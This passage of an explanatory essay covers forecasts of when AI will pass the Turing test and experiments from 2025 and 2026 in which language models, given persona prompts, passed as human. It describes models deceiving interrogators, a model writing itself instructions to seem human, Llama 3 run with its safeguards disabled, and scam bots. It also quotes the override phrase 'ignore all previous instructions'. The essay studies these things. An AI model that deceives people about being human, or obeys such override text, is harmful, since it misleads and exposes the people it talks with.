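| Long, informed, adversarial test | At least two hours, any format that includes language | Experts on AI | Half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses |

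The pass mark in the last row is odd because adding human witnesses makes the test much easier to pass, however expert the judges are. With one human witness, half the judges must find the AI more human than that person, which is what a perfect imitator would achieve on average. With five, half the judges only have to rank the AI above last place, and about five in six would do so for a perfect imitator. In October 2025, the median forecast for this test among 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029.

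The medians for the other two questions have moved much further. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and a report by Hadshar give the earlier figures, and Metaculus gives the latest.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
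| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the fall came during 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The weakly general median then stopped falling. From December 2024 to October 2025 the expected date stayed about two years away, although language models were improving quickly. January 2026 passed without the question resolving, and in the 2026 reading forecasters gave a middle range of September 2026 to November 2029.

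One explanation is that forecasters had been too optimistic about the machines. Another is that they came to doubt whether anyone would run a qualifying test. A Loebner-style contest is the hardest of the four conditions to arrange because it needs judges, human witnesses and an organiser, while the SAT and the pronoun questions are fixed tests that anybody can give to a model in an afternoon. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in 2023 that the silver medal was also the hardest condition to meet, because it was the only adversarial one. A median date combines both kinds of doubt, so readers can't tell from the date alone how much each contributed.

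### Waiting for a contest that had ended

Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened in September 2021, two years after the last Loebner contest. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. The question resolved as "ambiguous" because the contest is no longer held.

Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted far more interest, with 791 forecasters. The community forecast stood at 60% when the question closed to predictions, and the question was still unresolved in December 2024.

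The weakly general question asks for a test "of the type" that would win silver, so it does not depend on the prize itself. The site's administrators can accept a substitute, but they then have to decide what the Loebner judges were like. They noted that past judges had asked chatbots Winograd-style pronoun questions, and inferred that the test should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. A test judged by members of the public might not count, even if a chatbot met the medal's numerical threshold.

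Some forecasting questions depend on whether a machine *could* pass the test, so they can resolve without a contest. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". If no contest is held, somebody has to judge whether the system would have passed.

Manifold's headline date for this question is also easy to misread. It is a probability-weighted average of the possible years, so a small chance of a very late date makes it later. A trader noticed that the site displayed 2031 when the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier.

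### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute included a similar test in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-range questions) made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. One question was when a single AI system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

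Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, also reported the institute's post-tournament survey on the chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world to a comparable degree.

| Group | Median date for the system that passes (5th to 95th percentile) | Forecasters | Chance of labour replacement or a comparable transformation by 2070 | Respondents |
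|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 32–34 | 13% | 78 |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 23–24 | 25% | 59 |
| AI experts | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9 | 20% | 23 |

The typical superforecaster gave even odds that a machine would pass the test by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI could replace human labour by 2070. The comparison isn't exact, because more people answered the survey, they had no incentive to be accurate and they didn't confer. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless most of them expected that a machine could pass and still fall well short of replacing workers.

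The tournament's forecasts also predate ChatGPT, since forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before it came out. One team had already argued that a machine might meet the Turing test requirement within a decade if language models kept improving at their recent rate. With only nine AI experts, the difference between their forecast of 2046 and a nearby year means very little. The experts' disagreement with the superforecasters is more substantial, and it was wider on AI than on the tournament's other subjects.

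### The case for the test, and the objections

The forecasting group Samotsvety used a particularly demanding version of the test, defining AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of humans who has access to experts on various topics. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of such a system by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

A test like this has advantages for forecasters. It has no published set of questions for developers to train on. The SAT condition in the weakly general question is meant to prevent such training by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but this limit is very hard to check for a model trained on much of the web. Most people also understand the idea of a machine that passes for human without learning what a benchmark measures. Two hours of determined questioning would strengthen Dennett's inference from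 conversation to other abilities.

Critics of Samotsvety's forecasts objected that an AI might pass the test much earlier or later than it brought about the changes people worry about. Judges might still recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. This is French's seagull argument applied to AI's economic effects and dangers. A machine might also pass while regulation or high running costs kept it out of most jobs, and it might pose no great danger because it had no goals of its own or couldn't overpower humanity. The superforecasters' answers suggest that they took this second possibility seriously.

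Traders on Manifold raised more practical objections. Some pointed out that nobody seemed to be planning a high-quality test, and one thought such a question would most likely resolve by Kurzweil or Kapor conceding. Their wager provides for a session in 2029, but for the other questions a laboratory or university would have to recruit experts and pay for many hours of interviews, and it may see little reason to.

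Another trader was sure that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. Developers generally train their models to be honest, and a company has little to gain from a product that insists it is a person. But this objection matters less if users can get the same behaviour with a persona prompt, which tells a model what kind of person to pretend to be. In a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego, a persona prompt was enough for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to pass as human in five-minute conversations. Keeping up the pretence for two hours against experts is much harder, and a developer who refuses to train for it could still delay a pass by years.

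### Forecasting what AI does instead

Forecasters who accept these objections have looked for milestones more closely tied to AI's effects. Samotsvety's critics suggested economic growth, or the first year in which world energy use is more than 30% higher than in any earlier year. Governments and agencies already publish such figures, so no one has to run a special test. But the figures may change only after the most dangerous abilities have appeared.

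Another approach is to bet on a list of practical tasks. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI, and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that other supporters had raised the pool to $500,000, and that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk didn't respond. One of the tasks was to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Success at this task is easier to verify than success at impersonating a human, though a developer can also train for it directly.

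The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on the automation of AI research because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) defined an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. They forecast its arrival partly from how much AI already speeds up those engineers. Working 1.5 times as fast counts as a gain of 0.5. The forecasters estimate how quickly this gain doubles and extend the trend.

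By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had turned to the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

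Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

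Measurements like these let forecasters revise their dates long before a milestone is reached, but people still disagree about what reaching it would mean. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought a threefold acceleration of AI progress would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. It is also hard to establish whether the new milestones have been reached. A company is unlikely to fire all its researchers to test whether AI can replace them, so someone will again have to judge what would have happened.

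## The 2025 and 2026 experiments and whether passing matters

Language models first did well in two-party tests. In a 2024 experiment at UC San Diego, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of five-minute conversations, but they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so the model still fell short of a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, the cognitive scientists who ran the experiment, then tried the harder three-party format and released their first results in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the full account, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences with a longer replication.

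### Jones and Bergen's games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. After up to five minutes, the interrogator judged which was the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in just over four minutes.

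The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed every reply according to its length, so that fast replies wouldn't reveal the machine.

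Jones and Bergen added GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA for comparison. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check on the interrogators. If they couldn't tell it from a human, they were probably guessing, and a score near 50% for a modern model would not be evidence that it seemed human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
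|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

These are win rates, so interrogators who compared GPT-4.5's persona with a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times in four. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every machine, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and current slang, but most of them still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

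The 15-minute games address the complaint that five minutes is too short. Another 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, which they couldn't end early, and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it.

The persona made a large difference. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass. But the researchers chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so they supplied some of the skill in deciding whom to imitate.

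### Four verdicts on 108 games

Whether a machine has passed depends on the standard. LLaMa, with its persona, won 49 of its 108 games against the undergraduates, or 45%.

| Standard | Verdict on 49 wins in 108 games |
|---|---|
| Interrogators are wrong at least 30% of the time, as in Turing's forecast | Pass |
| The machine wins at least half its games | Fail, by five games |
| The win rate is not significantly below 50% | Pass |
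| The win rate is significantly above 50% | Fail |

Jones and Bergen mainly required a win rate not significantly below 50%, and they also tested whether each machine's rate was significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona meets all four standards. Turing's forecast is lenient enough that GPT-4.5 meets it without the persona, with an overall win rate of 36%, and ELIZA comes within seven points of meeting it.

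A win rate that is not significantly below 50% is easy to mistake for proof that the machine and the humans are equally convincing. It means only that the data can't rule out 50%, and they may not rule out much lower figures either. For LLaMa's 49 wins, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so undergraduates may really be able to identify it in as many as 64% of games. (Jones and Bergen print a P value of 0.08 for this result, but their own test statistic implies about 0.17.)

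This standard is also easier to meet in small experiments. Suppose a machine's true win rate is 40%. In a trial of ten games, it would fall significantly below 50% only if it won one game or none, so it would pass about 95% of the time. In a trial of 108 games, it would still pass about 40% of the time. To show that two witnesses are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then run enough games to rule out a larger one. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 games per machine, and no machine played more than 254 in the five-minute studies.

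The ELIZA check only partly solves this problem. It shows that interrogators could detect a large difference between a machine and a person, but the difference between LLaMa and a person may be small. The problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5's result, because its win rate was well above 50% in both groups.

### Longer games, Finnish and old friends

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They followed Turing's article more closely than anyone before them, setting no time limit and using his man-and-woman game as the baseline. Students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand identified the computer in 36 of 37 games. In the man-and-woman game, they identified the man in only 16 of 37, which is consistent with a true rate between about 29% and 59%.

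Games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the usual five-minute limit had made earlier models look more convincing. But the length of a game didn't predict whether their interrogators identified the computer correctly, and GPT-5 and LLaMa later did well in 15-minute games. The model and its prompt are likelier explanations for GPT-4-Turbo's poor result. It was an older model, and it was told to answer in formal language, use no more than two sentences, and seldom ask a question back, which is rarely how people chat with strangers.

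*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a test in Finland that used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and let it write its own prompt. Each of 36 people questioned the model and another participant. Segersven and Henttonen expected the Finns to catch the model, because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written language. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions. The sample was also small, so the true accuracy of judges who reached a decision could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

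The judges' mistakes are more informative than the final score. Judges cited colloquial language as the sign of a human in 23 rounds, and they were right in two and wrong in 15. ChatGPT 5.2 had written itself instructions to leave some sentences unfinished, forget details, and avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. Bergen had doubted that models could do this unaided. He said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". ChatGPT 5.2 produced its instructions when asked, although the researchers helped by telling it how long the human's answer was.

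*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a presumably harder task, imitating a particular person. A language model was given ten years of one author's private messages and asked to pass as that author among friends and colleagues. When the author and the model both took part, interrogators picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed with a friend who was also impersonating the author, they picked the model in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%. The rules also made impersonation easier. Players had ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could not ask, for example, what they had given each other for their birthdays.

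*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour in October, is the largest study. It covers 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges, but in most trials the judge saw only a finished response, such as an image caption, and couldn't ask questions. The study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that judges who read conversations recognised the human side 66% of the time and the machine side 47%.

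In a live three-party version, judges could ask their own questions, and they identified GPT-3.5 every time. Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled fooled some of them, but less often as the conversation went on. The models were old by the time the paper came out, so the live result is weak evidence about current systems. Zhang and colleagues also recruited 33 AI experts for the language tests. The experts were better than other judges at recognising machine responses, but no better at recognising human ones.

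Judges still detect machines more often in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and reply aloud, and human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

None of these experiments used both expert judges and interviews as long as the two hours in Kurzweil and Kapor's wager. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies try both, pay interrogators for correct answers, and let them practise. In their games, interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the others.

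### What the interrogators were looking for

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, arithmetic and chess, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style, including typos, or how smoothly the conversation went.

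Interrogators tended to be right when they chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Knowing too much can therefore reveal a machine, which was Worswick's complaint about the population of Norway. The problem has become more serious as models have learned more. Some of ELIZA's wins came from interrogators who thought that an AI would never be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. The two were easy to confuse in 1950, when a machine's obvious weakness was that it couldn't think well enough. They add that interrogators can only compare a witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. That would explain how GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old, could seem more human than the human witnesses, who had no such instructions. It would also explain the Finnish judges'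 trouble with slang, and it implies that a machine's score could fall once people learn what machines can do.

The researchers dispute the suggestion that the models passed by using cheap tricks. They argue that in a three-party test a machine has to seem more human than half the people it meets, and that superficial tricks alone can't achieve that. It isn't clear why they couldn't, since an interrogator who judges by slang and typos will pick the witness whose slang and typos are more convincing, whatever else it can do. Better evidence against the cheap-trick theory is that the models kept up a relevant conversation for 15 minutes, which ELIZA couldn't.

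Turing test scores don't closely follow capability. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.5, but it won 59% of its games against Prolific workers, while GPT-4.5 won 76%. Some of that gap is probably because GPT-5 played longer games, since LLaMa's score also fell in those, from 65% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues found that the programs whose image captions scored highest on standard accuracy measures often weren't the ones that fooled the most judges.

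Imitation may track capability better when no humans take part. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models imitate one another, with a copy of the imitated model as the interrogator. The scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks. This may be partly because the model interrogators asked about science and logic more often than people do.

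### Is it human-level intelligence?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. An extract published in Briefly under the same title begins with GPT-4.5's 73%, then lists gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved with leading mathematicians and scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" today's systems are generally intelligent. (One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the experiment.)

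This argument depends little on the Turing test. As Johnson explains in a summary for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues place current models in the second tier, which they could do without results from any imitation game.

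*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a personal website, disputes details of Chen and colleagues' argument but objects more to the question they ask. It also notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in Science arguing that AI research should stop measuring itself by whether machines can imitate, match or replace people. *RogueAI* (2026), by computational linguists, says that models now routinely pass casual versions of the test and that few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

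Mathematics shows how much evidence of a model's ability now differs from evidence that it can pass as human. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks that did not depend on an interrogator's opinion (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In an imitation game, the same ability would be a handicap, because a witness who produced such a proof on request would obviously be the machine.

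Conversation still provides some evidence of a machine's abilities. A machine could in principle be excellent at proofs but unable to follow a joke, and the imitation game would expose that. But Jones and Bergen released GPT-4.5's result about 20 months before the Riemann proof, and the 73% was no help in predicting when a machine would find such a proof.

### Rapaport's defence of Turing

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport thinks much of this argument misses Turing's point. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. Turing predicted that people would change how they use words, and Rapaport sees that change in the millions who ask chatbots for advice and company without wondering whether the chatbots think.

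Rapaport argues that there are many similar Turing tests rather than a single one, and he would rather ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary person who chats with a model and notices nothing wrong has accepted it as intelligent, but an expert who looks for its weaknesses will find them, and the model fails that test. This helps explain why informed people disagree about whether machines have passed. Jones and Bergen's interrogators fit neither description, though, because they were ordinary people who knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine.

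He extends the idea by counting anyone who accepts Google's AI search summary as a judge who has passed the machine. That seems too generous, since the summary isn't presented as a person and the reader may trust it no more than an encyclopedia. His practical worry doesn't depend on counting these readers as judges. He thinks people who take a model's answers at face value can come to harm whether or not it has passed any test.

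### Counterfeit people

Passing matters most directly for deception, because the test requires a machine to deceive people. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, adding that they seem to be very good at it. Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to give up their social security numbers or vote for a party.

Jones and Bergen adopt Dennett's term "counterfeit people" for machines that can pass as human. They expect such machines to take over parts of jobs that consist of short exchanges, and perhaps to stand in for friends and romantic partners. They argue that counterfeit people could reduce the value of real conversation, just as counterfeit money makes people distrust real notes. Machines could have these effects without being intelligent in any deep sense.

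In one respect, the experiments understate the danger of scams. Interrogators knew that a machine was present and could compare it with a human, while the target of a scam usually has neither advantage. But besides passing as a person, a scammer may have to keep up the deception for weeks and then persuade the victim to act, and a 15-minute chat doesn't test either skill.

People may be able to learn to spot the machines. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators tried either, and those who did may already have been better at the task. Zhang and colleagues gave judges practice trials with the correct answers, but the judges' accuracy improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

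Automated judges have had mixed success at telling AI from humans. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports on an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. Zhang and colleagues found that simple statistical classifiers beat human judges at recognising machine-written captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people on conversations from a model that was not in their training data.
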